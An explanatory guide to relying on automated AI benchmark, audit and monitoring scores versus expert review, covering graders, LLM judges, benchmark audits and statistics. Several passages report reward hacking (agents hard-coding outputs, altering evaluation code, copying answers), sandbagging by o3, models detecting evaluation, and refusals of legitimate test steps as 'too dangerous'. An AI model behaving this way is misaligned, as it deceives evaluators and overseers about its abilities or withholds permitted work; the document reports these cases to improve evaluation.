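# When to accept automated evaluation, audit and monitoring scores, and when to send them to expert review

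## What automated scores are and what relying on them involves

An automated score is a number or verdict about a system or a case that software produces without a person judging the underlying material. AI developers use such scores to decide whether a new model is fit for release, and companies use them to choose between products. Regulators use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that benchmarks have a growing role in regulation and receive more trust than they deserve. Anyone who receives a score must either act on it as it stands or have an expert examine the underlying material.

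Three kinds of score come up most often in AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a percentage. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) explains benchmarks to lay readers as "standardized tests" for AI, and reports researcher Moritz Hardt's view that they are fundamentally broken but fixable. For example, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents (language models that plan and use tools in a loop) as an airline's customer service desk. The agent looks up records in a database and handles a passenger's request, and the score is the share of requests it handles correctly.

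In an automated audit, software tests a system against stated criteria and gives it a rating or a pass or fail. For example, before a company puts a chatbot on its website, software might send it a few hundred questions about suicide and self-harm, count the refusals, and pass it if it refuses often enough. This is a poor criterion, because a model that refuses every such question could do well on the test and still fail to direct a person in crisis towards human help. The AI developer Anthropic has pointed out this problem, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

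A monitor is software that watches a system in use and raises an alert when a set condition occurs. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how the company enforces its usage policy in real time and looks for new forms of misuse of its chatbot. The absence of an alert is also a score, because the operator takes it to mean that nothing needed attention. But it covers only what the monitor looks for, so a monitor for security attacks can raise no alert while the system gives customers wrong answers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

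### How a score is made

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes one evaluation in enough detail to follow it from task to score. The evaluation used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level computer security puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text called the flag.

Software called a scaffold gives the language model its instructions and tools. Here the tools let the model run commands and Python code inside an isolated machine. At each step the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the model receives the result before it proposes the next one. The evaluators allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt and ran the whole set ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. Each attempt left a transcript, or log, which is the full record of what the system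 was told, did and produced.

The next part of an evaluation is the grader, which marks an answer right or wrong. In this case it compared the submitted string with the true flag and recorded a pass or a fail. Few tasks have a single correct string, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the alternatives: looser text matching, unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should), and LLM judges (large language models that mark answers, often against a written rubric). People write the answer keys and rubrics, but an evaluation is still automated so long as no person directly judges whether each answer is correct, according to the definition in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine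 countries and the European Union.

Last, software combines the marks into one number, and the same agent can get very different scores depending on the method. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts at every task, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its average score is 70%. If the evaluator gives it five attempts at each task and counts the task as solved when any one succeeds, it scores 99.8%. If all five must succeed, which is closer to what an airline would want from a service desk, it scores 17%.

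### From score to decision

People who buy or release a model rely on what they infer from its score. Kirgis and colleagues separate three inferences so that each can be checked: from score to capability, from capability to usefulness in the real world, and from capability to safe and reliable deployment. Someone deciding on a release, a purchase or a sanction first infers a capability or property of the system from the score, then infers how the system will behave in use, and bases the decision on that.

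The Cybench evaluation shows how the first inference can go wrong. The score was unexpectedly low, so Dubois and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found several cases in which the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. The grader followed its rule correctly in recording these as failures, but a reader who took the score as a measure of hacking skill would have underestimated the model. A score can also overstate ability, for example when an agent passes a bug-fixing task by copying the repair from the project's version history. Anything that makes a score misstate what people take it to measure is a measurement fault. Some faults are large; Kirgis and colleagues cite two grading problems that led to underestimates of 16% and 17%.

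Even an accurate score describes only how a model behaves under test conditions. Rao and colleagues note that evaluators mostly test models in controlled settings before release. A model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and some models have been able to detect that they are being evaluated. Behaviour can also depend on the customer's set-up. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark of how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, on which Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheat probability of 11% and Grok 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the benchmark, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce this behaviour. If so, a business that is choosing between these models and gives such instructions may see rates quite different from the published ones.

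The final step is to make a decision based on the score. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. It also says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mentions purchasing as another use. The best-known case involving sanctions comes from outside AI. According to TechTarget's *What is automation bias*, the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 of the people who ran its branches, based on shortfalls that its Horizon accounting software had miscalculated.

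A score is not enough to make a decision, because somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually skip this step and publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities without explaining why those results indicate safety. This is one critic's reading, but readers can test it against any report by checking whether the report says what result would have stopped the release.

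### Why organisations automate

People rely on automated scores mainly because there is so much text to read. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined one attempt by an agent to produce a machine-learning research paper. The agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and the attempt generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the delegated work. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute (both rough rules of thumb), one person would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read it. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, and collected 2.5 billion tokens of records. Their software ran the attempts in parallel on hundreds of machines, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

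Automation also makes it easier to apply the same marking rule to every system. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who decide to automate tend to shift towards measuring what a machine can mark easily, which may be only a proxy for what they care about. It therefore advises them to compare automated marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

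Evaluators now automate much of the reading, too, using scanners. A scanner is software, usually a language model with a rubric, that searches transcripts for a stated kind of problem. Scanners help, but their output is also an automated score. Several judge models may agree on a label and all be wrong. Pilditch and colleagues note that agreement helps in assessing reliability, but validity requires comparison with a known truth, usually an expert's validated judgement.

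### Errors and over-reliance

A check can fail in two ways. A false positive is an alarm over a clean case. A false negative is a real problem that the check leaves alone. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a check catches, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it leaves alone. Take an invented scanner with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, searching 1,000 transcripts of which 50 contain cheating:

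| | Cheating | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner raises a flag | 40 | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| Scanner stays silent | 10 (false negatives) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Fewer than a third of the scanner's flags are correct. The absence of a flag is much more reliable, since only 10 of the 865 unflagged transcripts contain cheating. But those 10 are a fifth of all the transcripts with cheating, and reviewers who read only the flagged ones will miss them. If just 5 of the 1,000 transcripts contained cheating, the same scanner would raise about 100 false alarms for every 4 correct flags. An error rate measured in one setting therefore may not apply in another.

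Over-reliance means acting on a score whose error rate for that use is unknown and whose surprises nobody examines. A score is surprising if it falls outside the range the evaluator wrote down before seeing the result, and normal-looking if it falls inside. A company can rely heavily on a monitor without over-relying on it if it has measured how many cases the monitor misses, has decided that it can bear the loss, and investigates surprising scores. Automated aids can also improve people's work. *Automation*, a study, compared people on the same tasks with and without an automated decision aid. It found that people with the aid performed modestly better when the aid made no error, but missed problems when it failed.

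Automation bias is a related fault in the person who reads the score. It is the tendency to follow an automated output, or rely on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong output, as the Post Office did when it prosecuted despite contradictory evidence, and errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because no alert came. Expertise gives limited protection. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that experts as well as novices show complacency, a related lapse that occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. CSET's *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”* traces the bias to technical design and organisational procedure as well as to the individual user. Even if all its staff are alert, an organisation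 can over-rely on a score when nobody has collected the evidence that would contradict it.

### Accept, review or withhold

Expert review means having the material behind a score examined by someone competent to judge it without the score. For an AI agent, the material includes the transcript, the task instructions, and the grader's rubric and decision. A manager who only reads the rating and signs the form has not done an expert review. Large developers already use both automated scoring and expert review. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI combines automated tests with expert assessment, and Google DeepMind combines them with work by specialists who try to break a model's safeguards by hand. Expert time is scarce, so the practical difficulty is choosing where to use it.

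A score can be accepted, reviewed or withheld. Accepting it means acting on it as it stands. Reviewing it means having an expert examine the material before anyone acts, as Dubois and colleagues did with their low Cybench result. Withholding it means leaving it out of the decision, as Kapoor and colleagues did with one of their airline agents after discovering that leaked data had invalidated its results. A withheld score is different from a fail because the system remains untested on that point. Whoever is deciding needs other evidence or has to wait.

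Organisations usually decide in advance which scores go to expert review, by setting a rule called a review threshold. Without such a rule, scores are accepted by default. A surprisingly low benchmark result may prompt someone to read the transcripts, but an ordinary pass seldom does, and when a monitor raises no alert, its operator has no flagged item to examine.

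## How automated scores go wrong, and how often

A measurement fault can push a score up or down. A company may buy a coding agent that cannot do the work because its score was too high, or turn down one that can because its score was too low. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score is reassuring, so a model that fails a hacking test only because a tool was missing looks safer than it is.

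### Scores that come out too high

Developers train language models on large collections of public text. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and solutions, which evaluators call contamination, a model may repeat an answer that it could not have worked out.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks whose scores were standard in announcements of new models for about eighteen months. Each task is based on a bug that developers have already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the original bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. It passes if its change satisfies hidden tests, some checking that the bug is gone and others that nothing else has broken. Anyone can download these projects, including the fixes.

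OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested for contamination. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, official fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the official fix or exact wording from the task. In one case Gemini needed only the task's identification code. OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model could recite, so the test shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to scores.

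An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite web-browsing agents that came across the benchmark's own dataset on a public site, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for AI systems, and copied the answers. On Cybench, the set of security puzzles, agents found published write-ups that contained the flags. These lookups show up in the transcript, whereas contamination from training often leaves no trace there.

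In other cases the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that wrote the expected output directly into a program, and one that was told to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the scripts but read text files instead. Some agents have altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after finding that some models had copied repairs from a project's version history.

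Some tasks are too easy to pass. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at the rest will score about 70%, because a quarter of its guesses will be right. Similarly, some programming tests check only part of what the task asks for, so an incomplete repair can pass.

### Scores that come out too low

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found two main ways a test can reject a correct solution. In one task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another task, the description covers one fault in a mathematics library, but the tests check all three faults that the original repair fixed. Models often repaired the described fault and failed on the other two.

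Errors in the scoring itself have a similar effect. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of software tasks from the research non-profit METR, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. The 17% underestimate on CORE-Bench came from overly strict margins on numerical answers. Answer keys also go out of date. In Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, over half of the tasks changed in some way within a year.

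The agent may also lack software it needs or a large enough token budget. In many agent evaluations, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit that builds software for inspecting AI systems, raised performance on a security evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the standard scaffold lacked. One analysis that Kirgis and colleagues cite found that scores on cyber-attack tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the allowance in the Cybench evaluation described earlier. A low score under a small budget may be accurate for that budget but badly understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

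Refusals also lower scores, as they did in the Cybench evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, where the model ends the attempt, from soft refusals, where it stops working on the task without explanation. A model can also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. In tests by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer some science questions wrongly because scoring too well would count against it.

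Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them do not necessarily cancel out. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. An agent without that information would probably have failed. The broken test therefore lowers the scores only of models that have not seen the answer, and the resulting gap looks like a difference in skill.

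### What audits of benchmarks have found

Several organisations have gone back over their own or other people's benchmarks since the start of 2026. OpenAI examined part of SWE-bench Verified in February and SWE-bench Pro in July. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The proportions they found are only comparable with the denominators beside them:

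| Benchmark | Tasks that reviewers examined | Judged faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 286 of 731, chosen by an automated filter | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |

The figure people quote from the first audit, 59.4%, is the share of tasks found faulty (82 of 138) among those OpenAI picked because o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. Tasks with broken tests are bound to be common in such a sample, so 59.4% is not the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as a whole. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found over-specific tests in 35.5% of the tasks, tests for things the description left out in 18.8%, and other problems in 5.1%. Even if the remaining 362 tasks were all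 sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI was confident that the error rate was between 5% and 10%, partly because project maintainers had accepted all the original repairs. OpenAI's audit suggests that this estimate was too low.

Experts had already reviewed the benchmark. When OpenAI created it in 2024, three engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The later reviewers had more evidence because they could look at tasks that a capable model kept failing. A reviewer can much more easily notice that a test requires a particular function name after seeing a correct solution fail because of it.

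OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after its second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and flagged 286. Software agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI rounds the two results to about 30% of the public tasks. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate excludes any faults the filter missed.

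The engineers also chose overly lenient tests as the main problem more often than the agents did, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks against 4.1%. The other tasks the engineers flagged, about 25% of the benchmark, have tests that are too strict or instructions that are incomplete or misleading. If a correct solution could never pass those tasks, no agent could honestly score above about 75%. Yet the best score had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Either models can guess the unstated requirements in some of these tasks, or they have seen the solutions. Probably both happen, and nobody can tell them apart from the score alone.

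Benchmarks without complex software tests can also contain many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, and the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of problems, and Epoch expected most of these errors to be real. The final count, after human review, was higher. The only source on how scores changed is a weak one, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing agency's blog. It reports that scores rose for all models and that their ranking stayed broadly the same.

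In January, METR (2026) removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its suite and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third of the suite in all. It usually made these changes because the task descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors.

These benchmarks are not a random sample, so they don't show that a third of all benchmark tasks are faulty. Three of them were among the most widely used in the field, and their owners or users had reasons to look closely. Less prominent benchmarks may have had fewer checks. The audits also depend on judgement. Two teams separately checked the same 50 tasks of the airline service benchmark for faults and agreed on 41.

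A wrong answer key doesn't change the score of a model that would have failed the problem anyway, so a 42% rate of faulty problems does not mean that a score is wrong by 42 points. Wrong keys start to matter when models get good enough to find the right answers, and they can then account for most of the remaining failures. The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified in February was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures out of 500. OpenAI had found 82 faulty tasks among those that o3 struggled with. Some models pass some of these, so the two groups do not match exactly, but faulty tasks clearly caused a large part of the remaining failures. A small difference between two models' scores near the top of such a benchmark may therefore have little to do with their ability.

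### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

Even sound tests don't check everything that the maintainers of a software project care about, such as whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. A METR study by Parker Whitfill and three colleagues (2026) found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

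Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, The Decoder reports. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, the researchers adjusted the result using human-written changes as a baseline. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, according to a summary on daily.dev. The maintainers rejected changes for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to do the main thing the task asked for.

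These reasons point to different problems with the score. If a change does not do its main job, the tests were too lenient and the score overstated the agent's ability to fix faults. If the change works but is badly written, the score may measure that ability fairly but be a poor guide to how much work the agent will save.

METR does not claim that the result shows a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the change after comments from the maintainer. The study covers three projects, and its agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may write better code. Still, a score of 60% gives a buyer little reason to expect that the agent will resolve 60% of the company's own faults. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions a similar result from separate work, in which agents'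 performance dropped substantially when METR judged it as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm.

### How accurate LLM judges are

Legal advice, medical answers and research reports usually have no single correct answer and no test to run, so evaluators use LLM judges. They normally validate a judge by comparing its scores with an expert's, but experts also disagree with each other. A judge that agrees with an expert 70% of the time is poor if two experts would agree on 95% of cases, and quite good if they would agree on 65%.

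Agreement can also arise by chance. Suppose two markers each pass 80% of answers at random. They will both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two markers with the same pass rates agreed on 84% of answers, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

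Four recent studies compare judges with experts and experts with each other. *PRBench* (2025) had judges decide whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion in a rubric. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had judges choose the better of two AI-written research reports. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) looked at the quality of emotional support from chatbots, and *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) looked at diagnoses of hospital patients.

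| Study | Judge and experts | Experts among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | kappa 0.54 to 0.61 | kappa 0.59 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% agreement | 58% agreement |
| *What Users Cannot See* | kappa 0.63 to 0.72 | kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on three qualities |
| *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* | rank correlation 0.52 to 0.68 | lower on all dimensions |

On these figures, a good judge model agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The strongest evidence is from *PRBench*, where the judges and two experts marked the same responses against the same criteria. Two of the three judges reached the experts' level of agreement, and the third, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell somewhat short.

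The other comparisons favor the judge or rest on few cases. *The Alien Space of Science* used only 10 pairs of reports, and the 95% confidence interval for its 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. *What Users Cannot See* compared its judges with the average of two experts. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, which makes agreement easier, and the paper warns against concluding that the judges outperformed people. In the hospital study, a panel of LLM judges came closer to the original medical panels' scores than a second human panel did, but the second human panel rescored only 30 cases, while the LLM panel scored 300.

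Matching the experts is also a low standard when they often disagree with each other. On one of the three qualities in the emotional-support study, the two experts reached a kappa of 0.40. A judge that agrees with the experts at that level is as good as a single expert, but its score depends heavily on which expert the evaluators asked.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found less favourable results when language models assessed explanations for the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. The models' agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and they often gave conflicting assessments of the same document. The study used one expert and 30 documents, so this is only an indication. Still, deciding whether a passage supports a legal conclusion seems harder to delegate than checking whether an answer meets a written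 criterion.

The choice of expert reference can affect agreement rates as much as the choice of judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported how often the judge agreed with experts, with rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. In one of them, the judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. When experts disagree, it is easy to match at least one of them because nearly every possible verdict was chosen by someone on the panel.

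An agreement rate also doesn't show which way the judge errs. Suppose experts pass 60 of 100 answers, and two judges each agree with the experts on 80 of the 100. The first judge wrongly passes 10 answers and wrongly fails another 10, so its pass rate is 60%, the same as the experts'. The second wrongly passes 20 answers and makes no other mistakes, so its pass rate is 80%.

Several biases in LLM judges produce one-sided errors of this kind. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of its place in the order, often the first of two. Evaluators can detect this by swapping the answers and asking again. A judge with length bias prefers longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. A judge may also prefer text from its own model or a closely related one, which can favour a developer that uses its own model to compare its products with a competitor's. The size of these biases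 varies with the judge, the prompt and the material, so a figure from one evaluation is a poor guide to the next.

Adding more judges does not reliably remove these errors, because models from different developers may share them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared 14 judge models' ratings on a community-health dataset with each other and with human ratings. The human ratings only weakly resembled those of any model. Individual human raters could not be compared using the dataset's labels, so some of the gap may be ordinary human disagreement.

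### Why repeating the run does not help

An agent that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once. Averaging over more runs reduces this random error, but it doesn't reduce systematic errors, which push every run in the same direction. Broken tests, wrong answer keys, missing tools and lenient judges all cause systematic errors, and a confidence interval from repeated runs doesn't account for them.

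Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an agent produces a correct solution to any of them 80% of the time. On 10 of the tasks, the tests reject every correct solution. The agent can then pass only on the other 90, and its score will average 80% of 90, or 72%. A single run will typically land within about 3.8 points of that, the standard deviation for 90 attempts with an 80% chance of success. For the average of several runs, the evaluator divides 3.8 by the square root of the number of runs, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the result on either side:

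| Runs | 95% confidence interval | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.6% to 74.4% | 80% |
| 100 | 71.3% to 72.7% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 71.8% to 72.2% | 80% |

The interval never includes 80%, and more runs only make the evaluator more confident of the wrong number.

A different kind of interval accounts for the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the benchmark's own questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. In the invented example, ten runs would give an interval from about 67% to 77%. This interval better reflects the limits of 100 tasks, but it still excludes 80%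 because the calculation treats the tasks as a sample from a larger set made in the same way, with the same share of broken tests.

Repeated runs are still useful for finding out how consistent an agent is. In an example from METR, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would improve the estimate for the tasks with mixed results, but an evaluator could not learn from more runs whether the agent lacked the skill for the tasks it always failed or whether those tasks were broken.

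The same faults can distort measures other than the pass rate. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes their effect on predictability scores, which measure whether agents can predict their own success. An agent that is confident and solves the task looks overconfident if a wrong answer key marks it as failing. Removing tasks with known grading errors from the airline service benchmark improved the predictability scores of almost all the agents.

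Some shared errors arise only after the runs are over. METR makes six independent runs of each task, uses software and people to look for reward hacking, and has several reviewers check the suspicious runs. It still had to correct its published measurements in March 2026 because of a mistake in regularisation, a setting that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. More runs per task would not have exposed the mistake, because it was in the analysis of the results.

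## Deciding whether a score is surprising

Comparing a score with an expected range sometimes reveals a fault that repeated runs miss because it affects every run in the same way. This works only if the evaluator wrote the range down before seeing the score, since people can explain almost any number once they have it. If a new coding agent scores 81%, its developer may credit better training, and if it scores 55%, the developer may decide that the tasks are unusually hard. Either explanation could be true, but a developer who would have accepted both scores can't tell from either one that the test was broken.

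### Where the expected range comes from

Predictions usually start from the scores of earlier models. Suppose three successive versions of an agent scored 52%, 58% and 63% on a benchmark of 200 tasks. If the trend continues, the next version will score about 68%. With 200 tasks, chance alone can easily move the score by 6 or 7 points either way, so a reasonable range is 61% to 75%. An evaluator who doubts that the trend will continue should widen the range before the run. The note should also record the scaffold, the token budget and the grader, because the range holds only for that set-up.

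A specialist's forecast can account for a new training method and for tasks that the evaluator knows to be faulty, which a trend line through three points does not. The evaluator can also predict the score from a second measure, such as another benchmark of the same skill or experts' marks on a few dozen answers. As with panels of LLM judges, agreement between the two measures means little if they share the same fault.

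### How auditors set expectations

Financial auditors use a formal method, called a substantive analytical procedure, to decide whether a figure in the accounts is surprising. In the United States they follow *AS 2305*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors. The international equivalent is ISA 520, which Britain and Ireland adopted as the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009). Under both standards, the auditor predicts the figure, decides how large a difference to tolerate, and investigates any difference above that limit.

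CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* gives interest costs as an example. In an invented case, a company that owed £10 million at 5% all year should have recorded £500,000 of interest. If the auditor tolerates a difference of £20,000, a recorded figure of £512,000 needs no further work, but £590,000 does.

AS 2305 lists five sources for such predictions, and each has a close equivalent in AI evaluation:

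| Auditor's source | Equivalent for an AI score |
|---|---|
| Earlier periods, adjusted for known changes | Earlier models on the same benchmark and scaffold |
| Budgets and forecasts | A trend line or a specialist's forecast |
| Other figures in the same accounts | Scores on other parts of the same benchmark |
| Figures for the industry | Scores of comparable models from other developers |
| Non-financial data, such as floor space | A second measure, such as experts' marks |

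Some sources for an expected score are better than others. ISA 520 tells auditors to check whether a budget describes the results managers expect or the goals they hope to reach, and a developer's target for its next model needs the same check. In 2024, *Substantive analytical procedures*, from the US regulator PCAOB, proposed a ban on what it calls circular auditing, in which auditors build an expectation from the company's own figure. An AI evaluator comes close to this when it takes the expected score from a developer's launch announcement and then runs the developer's own test software, because a match shows only that the software gives the same answer twice.

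AS 2305 also explains why auditors catch more errors with detailed expectations. Monthly figures generally work better than annual ones, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. Errors can also cancel out in a benchmark score. Suppose half the tasks are in Python and half in Java, and the evaluator expects about 60% on each. Leaked answers raise the Python score to 75%, and a missing compiler lowers the Java score to 45%. The overall score is still 60%, so only an evaluator who wrote down a range for each language will notice.

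The acceptable difference depends on what is at stake. Auditors base it mainly on materiality, the size of error that could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, and under ISA 520 they tolerate less as the risk of error rises. Similarly, a buyer choosing between two models that are 20 points apart can tolerate an unexplained difference of 5 points, but that difference would be too large for a developer whose model is 2 points below a safety limit.

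Auditors disagree about how rigid this limit should be. In August 2026 the international standard-setter, IAASB (2026), proposed a revision of ISA 520. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) says the revision would cap the tolerated difference at performance materiality, which auditors set below full materiality to leave room for errors they do not find. The US proposal of 2024 also contained a fixed limit, and CAQ (2024), which represents audit firms, objected that a "bright line threshold" might restrict professional judgement. This concern is fair where the auditor is independent and knows the company well, but an AI developer testing its own model has an interest in the result, so it has more reason to commit to a limit in advance.

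When a difference exceeds the limit, the auditor may ask the company's managers to explain it, but should normally confirm their answer with other evidence. A figure close to the prediction is only limited evidence that the accounts are accurate. AS 2305 warns that these procedures alone are poorly suited to detecting fraud, because managers can adjust the accounts to produce the expected relationships. A model that underperforms on purpose could likewise score within the expected range.

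### Signs other than a high or low total

A result can be odd even when the total is within its range, as when a monitor raises no alerts. Suppose a monitor normally raises about five alerts a day, independently of each other. By chance, it will have a day with none about once in 150 days, so a silent day is more likely to mean that it has lost its connection or can no longer read the logs. If it normally raises one alert a day, more than a third of days will be silent, so a silent day is little evidence of a fault. The expected range for a monitor therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

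Identical results from unlike systems are also suspicious. If two models each have an even chance of passing each of 200 tasks, independently, they will get the same total about 4% of the time. Three such models will tie about once in 540 comparisons. A three-way tie is more likely to occur because the software recorded a default value or gave all three models the marks of one. Ties are common when scores are near 0% or 100%, because few scores are possible there.

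A third sign is a stronger system failing where a weaker one passes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort on a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out for itself. The scores mostly rise with effort, from 35.2% with none to 62.7% at the maximum, but Astra scored only 17.5% at the "low" setting. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, doesn't explain the dip. It may have to do with the set-up, because "low" scored slightly above "none" when ARC Prize ran the model with different software around it. Reading the transcripts would be the way to find out.

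Finally, two measures of similar abilities may disagree. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. When OpenAI looked at the attempts, it found that the benchmark's harness (another word for scaffold) discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

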